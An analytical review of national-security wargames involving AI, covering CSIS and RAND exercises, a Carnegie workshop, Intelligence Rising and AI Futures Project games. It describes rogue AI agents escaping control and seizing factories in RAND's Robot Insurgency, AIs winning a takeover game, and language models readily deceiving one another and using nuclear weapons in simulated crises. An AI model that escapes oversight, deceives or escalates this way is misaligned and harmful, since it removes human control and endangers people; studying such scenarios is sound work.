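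The choices in round one fit this pattern, although the averages did not differ significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options more often, trusting that a capable network would notice a faint signal. Those who did not know preferred mid-level moves that would test how Purple reacted. Such probes could look like preparation for an attack, and CSIS identifies them as a possible new route to inadvertent escalation.

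One significant result out of six is weak evidence. If AI knowledge made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold about a quarter of the time. The players had also talked to others in their room before answering, so one persuasive colleague could have influenced several answers.

The results that showed no difference also can't establish whether AI itself raises the level of escalation, though Jensen and colleagues take them as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Purple had AI in both treatments, and only the players' knowledge of it changed. The designers would have needed a group facing a rival without AI, which they recommend for future games. Purple's AI also never did anything unexpected, because people had written all of its moves beforehand.

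### An adviser that has to win trust

AI can also advise the people in charge during a crisis. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, where experts on technology and the region worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The workshop offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences.

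The experts immediately wanted to know how the AI assistant worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its answers with those of the human specialists in the room. This gave them more advice to weigh, so a tool meant to save time could easily have slowed them down.

The rival's use of AI could cause delay too. The workshop considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, while an angry public and Congress demanded action. Chivvis and Kavanagh note that the demands might continue even after the video was shown to be fake. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* recounts a real example from the brief war between India and Pakistan in 2025, when misinformation, some of it AI-generated, flooded social media in both countries and pushed each side towards a more aggressive stance.

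Slower decisions are not always safer, because a government that spends a day questioning its software may lose the initiative, as the allies did in the RAND game. The experts also saw the opposite risk, that an AI adviser with a great reputation might silence disagreement. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Whoever built the system would also gain influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the Pentagon to build it, since it has the most money for it, and a Pentagon system might favour different options from one built elsewhere.

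The George Mason game offers a little evidence about what such an adviser might add. GPT-4's committee suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a campaign to win public support, and a response to Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The humans told Jaffer and Jones afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. These suggestions were hardly escalatory. But GPT-4 ignored some direct questions and largely kept its initial priorities, while the humans changed theirs.

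More recent models have looked much less restrained when they play national leaders. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Payne was surprised by how readily they deceived one another. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's wargaming programme, said chatbots had produced similar results in her games.

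The models made these decisions with nobody to overrule them, so the results do not show what a president would do with a model's advice. The results may also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4 was mostly cautious in the George Mason game, and *How AI could make wars go nuclear* mentions other researchers who got less escalatory choices by changing the instructions. League and Dawson (2026) ran a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players, and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why the models tend to escalate.

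Researchers still need to run a simple experiment in which some human teams have an AI adviser, others have none, and all face the same crisis. Neither the Carnegie workshop nor the George Mason game did this. Repeating the experiment every year or two would also help, because the suspicion that experts showed in 2024 may not last. The general commanding US forces in South Korea has since told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions.

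### Machine speed or human caution

The larger dispute is over whether leaders will keep control once both sides have automated much of their forces, or whether a flash war will escalate faster than they can respond. Speed could cause trouble even if the automated systems work as intended. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating an example in which an American conventional missile launch against a Chinese target fails. An AI system reassigns the strike to a submarine near the Chinese coast, which leaves China seconds instead of minutes to decide whether the incoming missile is nuclear.

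Horowitz describes how a state that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly might take dangerous precautions, such as letting local commanders use nuclear weapons or planning to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. People would still make the decisions, but they would make some in advance and have to rush the rest.

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also gives reasons to expect caution in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable. He argues that leaders dislike losing control over decisions, above all those about nuclear weapons. Militaries test their systems and want them to work, so uncertainty about an algorithm gives them a reason to keep it away from the most important decisions. Fast software might even give leaders more time to check whether a missile launch was real, by warning them of it earlier.

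The players' behaviour mostly supports the second view. In the Hoover session that Keating attended, every group kept a human in the loop. The Carnegie experts questioned their adviser. In round one of the CSIS exercises, players in both treatments looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders directly, and some were willing to slow their operations to leave time for diplomacy. They also worried that Purple's warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but they sent the flights anyway to see what Purple was doing.

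But all of these players had time to be cautious, because the crisis paused while they talked. An exercise about machine speed would need to let both sides' systems act between turns, so that players sometimes returned to a changed situation. The players' preference for control shows what leaders would want, which proponents of the flash-war argument do not really dispute.

The two sides also tend to have different systems in mind. Caution is most plausible for nuclear launch or a major attack. It is harder to maintain in cyber defence and missile interception, where waiting for a person to approve each response could mean losing the network or the ship. Players in the RAND game set missile defences of this kind to fully automatic. A leader could therefore leave every major decision to people and still face a crisis that began with two defensive systems reacting to each other. The main disagreement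 is over how often that would happen and whether leaders could stop it in time, and none of these games measured either.

Horowitz thinks both views could be right at different times. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves and stop checking its mistakes, which is known as automation bias. He cites the American Patriot batteries that misidentified friendly aircraft and fired on them in 2003. Accidents and disappointments can then lead to a "trust gap", in which people refuse to rely on a system that has become better than they think. With enough experience, their trust should come to match its performance. On this account, the Carnegie experts' wariness reflected one possible stage in people's changing trust in AI. Research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggests that people who know only a little about AI are especially prone to overconfidence.

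He also expects a state's willingness to take risks with AI to depend on its nuclear forces. A country confident that it could retaliate after a first strike has little reason to automate its warning or launch systems, while one that fears losing its whole arsenal in minutes, as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan might, has much more. CSIS gave both of its fictional powers a secure ability to retaliate, so by this reasoning its players could most easily be cautious. None of these exercises had anyone represent a weaker nuclear state, where players would have the strongest reason to let a machine decide.

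## How did players respond when they could not tell an AI accident from an attack?

In most of the games described so far, players knew whose weapon had fired. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, they did not know who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They wanted to confront China if it had caused the attack, but they needed its help to stop the AI agents if those had acted on their own. When players learned in the second turn that nobody controlled the agents, those in all four runs said cooperation with China would be vital.

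It is less clear from the exercise what players do while they are still unsure. Smith and colleagues report what the groups discussed and what they would want under each explanation, but not which course each group recommended to the president in the first turn.

### An attack through cars, robots and water systems

The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A vast cyberattack causes disruption across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. It targets "cyber-physical systems", meaning computers that control something in the physical world. These include driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. American intelligence reports similar attacks around the world but cannot say who is behind them.

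The first-turn briefing implicates some foreign states, and the president's advisers have military options for deterring or defeating them. They can also consider shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents, so rogue AI was among the suspects from the start. The players also knew the exercise was about AGI, which gave them good reason to suspect an AI. Officials in a real crisis would get no such hint, and might spend days investigating the usual foreign governments before anyone suggested that no government was responsible.

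By the second turn, a week later, the AI agents behind the attack have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for instance by taking over factories. They are damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knows their goals.

### Who played

The four groups were similar in size but very different in experience.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
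| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND counted 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. That group came closest to a real Principals Committee. The third run had one current or former official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

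The former officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations. The current ones were mostly civil servants, with a few military officers. RAND invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. It first sought officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then others whose agencies AGI might affect. The groups therefore probably knew more about AI than a typical cabinet, and may have taken the idea of a rogue agent more seriously.

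Smith and colleagues do not break down the results by group, so readers cannot tell whether the former deputy secretaries reacted differently from the junior analysts. RAND also adjusted the scenario and the proposed courses of action slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. Patterns common to all four groups are therefore more reliable than any detail from a single run.

### A different response for each suspect

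In every run, players debated who was most likely to have launched the attack. Their preferred responses fell into three groups.

| If the culprit was | Players said they would want to | China would be |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | An enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable member of the coalition |
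| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | A necessary partner |

The concern about Taiwan makes sense if the cyberattack was the first step in a larger attack. A country planning an invasion has good reason to cause chaos in America first, as Beijing does in CSIS's Red Kraken game.

The second turn always confirmed that a rogue AI was responsible, so players only predicted how they would respond to an attack by China or terrorists. No group had to advise a president who knew that China had killed 26 Americans. It is easier to call a hypothetical attack an act of war than to recommend fighting a nuclear power over a real one, and some players might have backed away from their predictions if the second turn had confirmed that China or terrorists were responsible.

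The table also omits the possibility that a Chinese laboratory could lose control of agents that Beijing never meant to release. Investigators could correctly trace the code to that laboratory, and the president might still respond to the accident as though it were an attack. The players seem to have seen this danger, because they asked for a way to identify the origin or owner of an AI agent and a separate way to determine whether an attack was intentional.

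If an American company's AI agents escaped and damaged Chinese power stations, Beijing would likewise have to decide whether to believe Washington's explanation. None of the four groups had to give such an explanation.

### Why preparing to fight China rules out its help

Smith and colleagues report that players saw a military deployment and cooperation with China as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking China to collaborate closely against a rogue AI.

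To lock down networks together, the United States and China would each have to tell the other which of its systems were infected and how the agents got in. That would reveal weaknesses to a rival, which is hard enough in peacetime, and China would be very unlikely to do it while American forces were moving into position against it. Beijing would know it had not ordered the attack, so it might also conclude that Washington was using the deaths in Los Angeles as a pretext. The two countries would then be escalating inadvertently while the agents kept spreading.

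The United States can still mobilise after contacting Beijing, but if it mobilises first, Chinese officials may be unwilling to discuss network security. This favours making the call before moving ships. However, if China is guilty, the call gives it more time and shows how little the Americans know.

The certainty advisers need before they recommend mobilising depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose that confronting an innocent China while a rogue AI spreads would be twice as bad as failing to confront a guilty one. Mobilising would then make sense only if the advisers were more than two-thirds certain of China's guilt. If failing to confront a guilty China were twice as bad instead, one-third certainty would be enough. Two advisers could therefore agree about the intelligence and still disagree about what to do, and faster attribution would help them only if it left little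 doubt.

Advisers may not need to identify the culprit. China's help would be useful against either terrorists or a rogue AI, so before approaching Beijing they mainly need to know whether Beijing was responsible. Some evidence would bear directly on that question. For example, if the agents had also wrecked Chinese factories and power systems, a deliberate Chinese attack would be less likely, although an escape from a Chinese laboratory would remain possible.

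### Steps that made sense whoever was guilty

Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which they could take before anyone had established who or what was to blame. They wanted to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military systems, especially those for command, control and communications. They proposed cutting off data centres that might have been compromised, and they wanted plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

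These steps are mostly defensive, and the United States could take them without accusing anyone, but it could still regret them. A country about to start a war would also secure its military communications, so if China noticed that step, it might mistake it for preparation for war. Cutting off a data centre also cuts off whoever relies on it, which could include hospitals and banks.

The players were much less sure about larger shutdowns. All four groups wanted to switch off machines that the attack might have infected and to unplug critical infrastructure before the attack reached it, but they doubted that the government could do either. They did not know which systems were most at risk. Lacking a better guide, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but it covers whole sectors of the economy, so an official could not use it to decide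 which water plant to disconnect first. The players also worried about the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do, and nobody had the estimates they asked for.

Private companies would have to carry out much of any shutdown. Players noted that many of the robots might be imports, so the government would also need to work with foreign manufacturers. If some of those manufacturers were Chinese, even a defensive shutdown in the United States might depend on help from China.

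Two groups discussed building shutdown switches into machines such as driverless cars and robots in advance when the facilitator asked them to work backwards from the crisis. They raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every driverless car would be an obvious target for hackers. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, since an infected robot might not obey a command sent to its software.

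### Fear of another attack

In all four runs, players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

The reasoning is understandable. Waiting a few days for better evidence does little harm if the attack is over, but if another could come tomorrow, every day of investigation puts more lives at risk, and the officials who advised patience will have to explain themselves afterwards.

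The prospect of another attack is a reason for players to act quickly, whoever caused the first one, but it should not make them more willing to confront China, because it is not evidence that China did it. If rogue agents are responsible, moving warships towards Taiwan will not prevent the next attack, and the most urgent task may be to call Chinese engineers.

Smith and colleagues do not show that the players made this mistake. They do not say what the "more aggressive" responses were, and a drastic shutdown of American networks could count as one. The finding is again about how players expected they would respond.

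In Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario, players argued for sabotaging a Chinese AI system although nobody had established whether China, a runaway AI or a third party was behind a wave of cyberattacks, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. They also believed that China might be gaining a lasting advantage, so uncertainty about the culprit cannot fully explain their aggression. Cyber Surprise is one of the five scenarios in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026.

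### Once players knew that nobody controlled the AI

The news in the second turn led players in all four runs to call for international cooperation that included China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also asked for diplomatic plans they could use immediately, because they did not think governments could organise such cooperation from scratch in time.

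The news cleared China of the attack and also revealed a danger to every country, including China. Either could explain why players wanted to cooperate. Many thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible, which made help from anyone attractive. A smaller incident, in which a few rogue agents damaged only American systems, would clear China just as fully but give the two countries much less reason to work together. The four runs do not show what players would do in that case.

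Nobody played China, so the game did not test whether Beijing would accept the American offer. In a real crisis, Chinese officials would hear from Washington that AI agents belonging to no one, possibly built by an American company, were loose in Chinese networks, and they would have to work out whether this was true. The American players needed a week and a definite answer from the game's designers before they would treat China as a partner. Beijing might need just as long to reach the same view of the United States.

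RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) gives some reasons for optimism. It argues that neither country could, on its own, manage a crisis set off by autonomous agents, and that both want to avoid a war through miscalculation. It also notes that in November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. But it suggests that further progress will take deliberate diplomacy. The nuclear agreement was a statement of principle, and neither government had to open its networks or rely on the other's evidence, which both would have to do to fight a rogue AI together.

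The players who wanted China's help also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the United States while it dealt with the cyberattack. Such measures could include some of the same military movements that would make cooperation impossible. Learning that China was innocent reduced the conflict between cooperation and deterrence but did not remove it, because China could still use the crisis to put pressure on Taiwan.

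### Fighting an opponent that does not talk

All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Since the agents had spread around the world, some of the targets would be in other countries. A strike on a Chinese data centre would look like an attack on China unless Beijing had agreed to it. The widest-reaching electromagnetic pulses come from nuclear explosions high above the ground, which no nuclear-armed rival could safely ignore. The United States would therefore need China's consent for the more drastic options, as well as its technical help.

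One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need another trusted way to communicate. The back channel to Beijing could have the same problem, because a Chinese official who received an urgent American message about rogue AI would have to wonder whether the AI had written it.

The agents never communicated with the players, so the players had to guess the agents' goals. Players wanted to know more about what might motivate a rogue AI and how to talk to one, and they asked for rules of engagement for such an opponent. Deterrence was of little use because it works by threatening something the opponent values, and nobody knew what these agents valued. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need its own AI for cyber defence, and wanted plans for developing it quickly even during an attack.

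Two groups also discussed the public. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second, they argued about the public's role without reaching agreement. Some players thought citizens could help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

### A pandemic that began with an accident

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises presented more players with a different shared danger, involving an escaped virus and a race for similar weapons. If a common threat and an innocent explanation were enough to make players cooperate, they should have cooperated often in these ten runs.

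Shenk and colleagues report that their 119 players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. The players also wanted to monitor the spread of the technology and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Cooperation with a rival is not among the main findings the paper highlights. The players debated whether AI had transformed biological threats or merely made existing ones worse, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. They also discussed what would deter a state from building such a weapon and what would lead to escalation.

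The race for weapons may explain the difference. The players could see that an accident had started the pandemic, but other countries were trying to make the next virus on purpose. Scientific data that would help a rival treat its patients might also help its weapons programme. In Robot Insurgency, the agents belonged to nobody and no government wanted more of them. On this reading, players cooperate more readily when what escaped is useless to everyone, but most AI systems are useful to someone.

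This explanation is tentative because the findings that Shenk and colleagues highlight mainly concern American preparedness, and players may have had ideas about diplomacy that are not among them.

### When China really is the attacker

Players who suspect China in RAND's Societal Warfare games are right. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China runs a covert influence campaign that exploits Americans' worries about AI safety and about losing their jobs to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven of these two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers playing the Principals Committee.

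Players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. Part of the difficulty is inherent in a campaign that combines them. An angry crowd outside a data centre may consist entirely of Americans with real grievances, some of whom came because of a post written in China. Both China and the protesters would then have contributed to the trouble.

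State and local officials may be the first to deal with such a campaign, and RAND found that they might have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies. A local police force could easily treat a fire at a data centre as vandalism, and anyone looking for a national pattern might not hear about it for days.

Players in Robot Insurgency expected to choose their response based on who was responsible, but players in the Societal Warfare games had less to gain from naming the culprit. They found that China's messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. People who distrust the government may not believe its accusations against China either. RAND also concludes that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate against such a campaign, so a government could correctly blame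 China and still have no response that works.

RAND recommends that the United States and its allies investigate such campaigns and assign blame together, but says that they lack the mechanisms to do so. A joint finding might persuade more people than an American one, though it would probably take longer to reach.

The two sets of games illustrate opposite mistakes. Robot Insurgency shows how Washington could blame China for something nobody ordered, and Societal Warfare shows how it could overlook a real Chinese attack by mistaking it for domestic unrest. If officials demand stronger evidence before accusing China, they will make fewer false accusations but miss more real attacks. Only better evidence reduces both risks, which is a good argument for the investment in rapid attribution that Robot Insurgency players requested.

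### When new information adds to the confusion

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis that begins with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference appear later, along with weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China has achieved AGI.

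Players in Robot Insurgency start with an apparent attack and learn that it was a kind of accident, whereas players here start with a possible accident and then find reasons to suspect an attack. The order could matter a great deal because people tend to interpret new evidence in light of their first explanation. A team that had spent an hour assuming a laboratory accident might dismiss signs of interference, or it might feel deceived and turn on China more sharply than a team that had suspected China all along.

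The simulation's players also faced a harder kind of uncertainty than RAND's, who received a definite answer after one turn. Each new report gave the teams something else to doubt, and they had to work out how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the danger and what response would be proportionate. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. RAND's players had wanted such plans, but Huang doubted that anyone could write one that covered every contingency.

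Some participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign governments, including China's. Whoever played China could therefore have denied involvement, offered help or exploited the confusion, none of which was possible in Robot Insurgency. The Institute for Security and Technology does not report what they did, or whether those playing the Americans believed them.

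## Did players attack a rival's AI programme or seek a deal?

Players attacked rivals' programmes and sought deals, sometimes in the same game. The race to build advanced AI causes the crisis, and players must choose whether to speed up, negotiate or launch a preventive attack, which is a strike or sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. They were most willing to use force when they thought the rival was about to win. They also made agreements, but cheating was common. The games provide much less evidence about what players would do if an AI went wrong during the race.

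### Forty-three races

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, which has four or more sides, each a government or a company such as Microsoft or Baidu. In an online version, players assigned AI researchers each round to projects that unlocked new technologies. They could also take two actions using their military, diplomatic, financial or cyber power. A game master told them the results, sometimes after rolling dice.

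Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players typically split into an American and a Chinese bloc, with each country's companies siding with its government. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI", which every side was trying to build. Players sometimes used force earlier in the game too, mostly over Taiwan, where fighting could interrupt the supply of advanced chips. These interruptions slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

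Players routinely committed other hostile acts. Cyber espionage was widespread, and the theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) was one of the most common events in the games. Unlike sabotage, theft helps the thief catch up without slowing the victim down. It might make an attack less likely, since a government that can copy its rival's model has less reason to bomb the data centre.

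Players reached international agreements to slow down and focus on safety, but usually only after governments had taken control of their companies or partnered with them. Even then, the sides struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a deal guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also became more accepting of China "winning" if such a deal was in place. The logic is that players attack because they fear what the winner will do to them, and a credible guarantee would reduce that fear.

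Rival teams also often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. If real races tend to end in ties, a government that attacks for fear of finishing second may start a war to prevent a rival's lead of a few weeks.

These findings are what three lead facilitators recalled in a structured interview with an independent expert. They cover almost 200 hours of play, at four to five hours per game, but when facilitators say that something happened "often", they could mean 15 games or 35. The game is also meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is likely to produce plenty of catastrophes. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project validates fears of a reckless race, which is too strong, because the games only show that people tend to race when they play a game about a race.

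### How one agreement ended in a nuclear strike

The game master and players of one online game later published accounts of it. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. A side could win by staying three points ahead of every other side in military, diplomatic, financial or cyber power for a full round. China began with five cyber points and the United States with four.

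In the first rounds, advanced AI seemed far away. The American players wanted an international body that would speed up safety research and hold back everything else. China's player told the others that Beijing was worried about rapid progress in AI, but secretly spent heavily on cyber power. The others came from a training programme in AI safety, so the player expected them to be kind and to want a happy ending, and planned to take advantage of that.

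The negotiations lasted about six years of game time and produced the "Singapore Agreement". Under its terms, Washington would stop Alphabet from developing more capable AI, Beijing would do the same with Tencent, and all safety research would be public. But the agreement had no arbiter, and companies that no player controlled had not signed it and continued their research. China's player also omitted a no-hacking promise from a revised draft, and an American player who was short of time signed the draft without noticing.

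The agreement prevented one war. After American and Chinese vessels sank each other near Taiwan, China backed down because the AI talks could not continue while the two countries were fighting.

Then the Americans realised that China's cyber lead was about to win it the game. They privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which broke the agreement. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. The player feared that a company outside the agreement would build AGI first, and thought that if anyone was going to build it, it should be the company that had done the most safety work. The player did this research openly because they hadn't understood how secret actions worked.

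The Americans had already used both their actions for the round, so they could not stop Alphabet. China's player, believing that AGI was very close, immediately launched cyberattacks on Alphabet's servers and a conventional attack on its headquarters in California. Alphabet had so few researchers left that its last attempt at AGI failed. The Americans offered to submit to Chinese leadership, but a dice roll ruled this out, and their president fired nuclear weapons at China's technology companies and cyber forces. China won anyway. It spent years testing its own AI before using it to establish communist rule worldwide.

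The players' choices changed as AGI seemed to get closer. While it was distant, an agreement required giving up little, and China could use the time to build up its strength. Once Alphabet seemed to be a step away from AGI, China chose to attack within a single round. Alphabet's player was surprised that China had not reacted to similar research by the companies that nobody was playing. So China probably chose to attack both because Alphabet was so close to AGI and because it had openly broken a promise.

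China acted partly out of fear, but its player admitted that the attack was also a chance to weaken the United States, and that the broken agreement made the attack easy to justify. A government in that position might claim, and perhaps believe, that it was only protecting the world from dangerous AI.

The American players broke the agreement because of a different deadline, set by the game's rules. A country won by having more cyber power than its rivals for a certain length of time, which is not how real countries win. Without that rule, the Americans could have accepted China's lead and kept the agreement. One of them wrote afterwards that a Chinese victory would have been better than the catastrophe that followed, and wished the game had let everyone win together.

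### Six committees and a Chinese moonshot

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had no winner, and nobody played China. Its six groups of presidential advisers dealt first with China's 12-month AGI programme and then with an American company that claimed to have AGI already.

Players disagreed about what to do, and Predd and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two beliefs. One was about which danger was greater. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Players who emphasised safety recommended seeking an understanding with Beijing through steps that could reduce America's lead.

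The other belief was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. These players felt they had little time, although everyone had read the same 12-month figure. This was partly because players defined AGI differently, so they disagreed about how long the government would have to act once someone claimed to have built it.

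This is good evidence that a deadline alone does not produce a preventive attack. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random. A player who already distrusted China may have readily believed that a Chinese AGI would be a permanent disaster, in which case hawkishness led to the belief about AGI.

It's also unclear how many players wanted to use force, because "countering" China's progress could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage. The most common proposals for speeding up American AI were peaceful. Players often advocated more investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

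The second turn reversed the two countries' positions. If a one-year Chinese programme was alarming enough to justify hostile action, an American company's claim to have already finished would give Beijing an even stronger reason to attack. In a two-sided game, the American players might have had to defend the company's data centres. This game had only one side, so they could debate how much to support the company without an opponent trying to stop them.

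The players knew that both claims might be false. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly and for itself. A company looking for public money has a reason to exaggerate, and its exaggeration could frighten a rival government into a preventive attack.

The players in RAND's Cyber Surprise, who argued for sabotaging a Chinese AI system, also feared a lasting Chinese lead. But in Two Moonshots China had only started a research programme, while in Cyber Surprise somebody was already carrying out cyberattacks. The Cyber Surprise players may have seen sabotage as self-defence, so we can't conclude that fear of falling behind would have been enough to make them argue for it.

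Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as preparedness, not prediction. RAND did not design it to measure how often officials choose sabotage, so counting hawks and doves across the six runs of Two Moonshots would go beyond the exercise's intended purpose.

### Games about attacking first

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game specifically about preventive attack. The danger in the game is that one country attacks the other's AI "ecosystem" to protect its own lead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first. The attack could involve military force, cyber warfare or anything else beyond the normal limits of peacetime policy. In RAND's Societal Warfare games, by contrast, the designers wrote China's attacks on American AI infrastructure into the scenario, so those attacks are not evidence of what a player would choose.

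The researchers wanted to know when competitors would resort to preventive action, how beliefs about AI timelines would affect the risks they took, and what would make the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater does not yet prove that short timelines lead to attacks.

In both Two Moonshots and the Singapore Agreement game, the effect of players' beliefs about how close AGI was is hard to separate from the effects of their temperaments, their distrust of each other and the events of the story. A convincing test would tell some teams that the rival was one year from AGI and others that it was five years away, and change nothing else.

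Unlike games that end when somebody builds AGI, RAND's earlier game Tsunami also covers what happens afterwards. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), players act as national leaders who have to bring AGI into their own societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. If adopting AGI takes years and causes unrest in the country that gets it first, a rival has more time to catch up and less reason to launch a preventive attack on the day of the breakthrough.

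### Why it mattered who was worried

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise in which some players represent governments and AI companies and another plays the AIs. The AI player draws the AIs' goals at random from a set that includes harmless, harmful and mixed goals. Outsiders know about the results mostly from participants. One participant has described two games that started from opposite assumptions about which government was most afraid of AI.

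In the first game, American leaders were much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects them to be in reality. They led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, China was the worried and competent government. It considered both American dominance and human extinction unacceptable, while most other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts would. This time there was no successful pause, and the AIs won easily.

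The participant attributes the outcomes to bargaining power. In the first game, the United States could expect to win the race if talks failed, though with some risk that AI would take over. China was losing, so it had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the second game, neither the American government nor the leading company took the danger seriously, so China had nothing to offer them. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

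On this account, wanting to cooperate is not enough, and it matters a great deal whether the side that wants to slow down is ahead. The leader can offer a concession, but the side that is behind is asking the leader to stop just short of winning, and has little left except threats if the leader refuses. Someone else involved in the game thought China could have played more aggressively, and wanted to try again with China pushing harder for an early deal. The game begins only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so China had little time for either.

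During the second game, conventional missiles destroyed enough data centres to remove much of the world's computing power, but this did not save the humans. It also made Taiwan more important, because its monthly chip output was now a larger share of the world's total. If Taiwan normally adds 3 per cent to the world's computing power each month and strikes destroy 70 per cent of that power, the same monthly output would add 10 per cent to what is left. A preventive attack on data centres could therefore increase the temptation to fight over chip factories.

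Two games are very little evidence, and the accounts of both come from a single participant's notes. The starting assumptions also strongly influenced the results. The designers had made the American government fearful and competent, so it was always likely to seek a pause. Its success is therefore better evidence about whether a pause could help than about whether Washington would want one.

### Different rules, different choices

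The exercises disagree about whether fear of losing leads to force, and their rules and roles explain some of the disagreement.

| Exercise | Who played the rival | What rules, roles or script encouraged | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Live players | Competition for AI; in the online game above, one side could win outright | Spied, made agreements and often cheated; the losing bloc often used force |
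| Two Moonshots | Nobody | Advising the president; no winner | Split between countering China, accelerating and seeking an understanding |
| Cyber Surprise | Nobody | Advising the president during cyberattacks | Argued for sabotage |
| AI Futures, worried United States | Live players | American leaders wanted a pause | Agreed on a pause |
| AI Futures, worried China | Live players | Chinese leaders feared both AI and American dominance | Failed to pause; missiles destroyed data centres |

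*thoughts on ai safety megagame design* discusses giving each faction its own way to win, with everyone losing if the AI wins. Players would then try to hold the AI back, but they would also see that they could win by sabotaging one another. The designer finds a game without victory conditions more "scientific" but less satisfying to play. Adding victory conditions to make a game more enjoyable may therefore also produce more sabotage.

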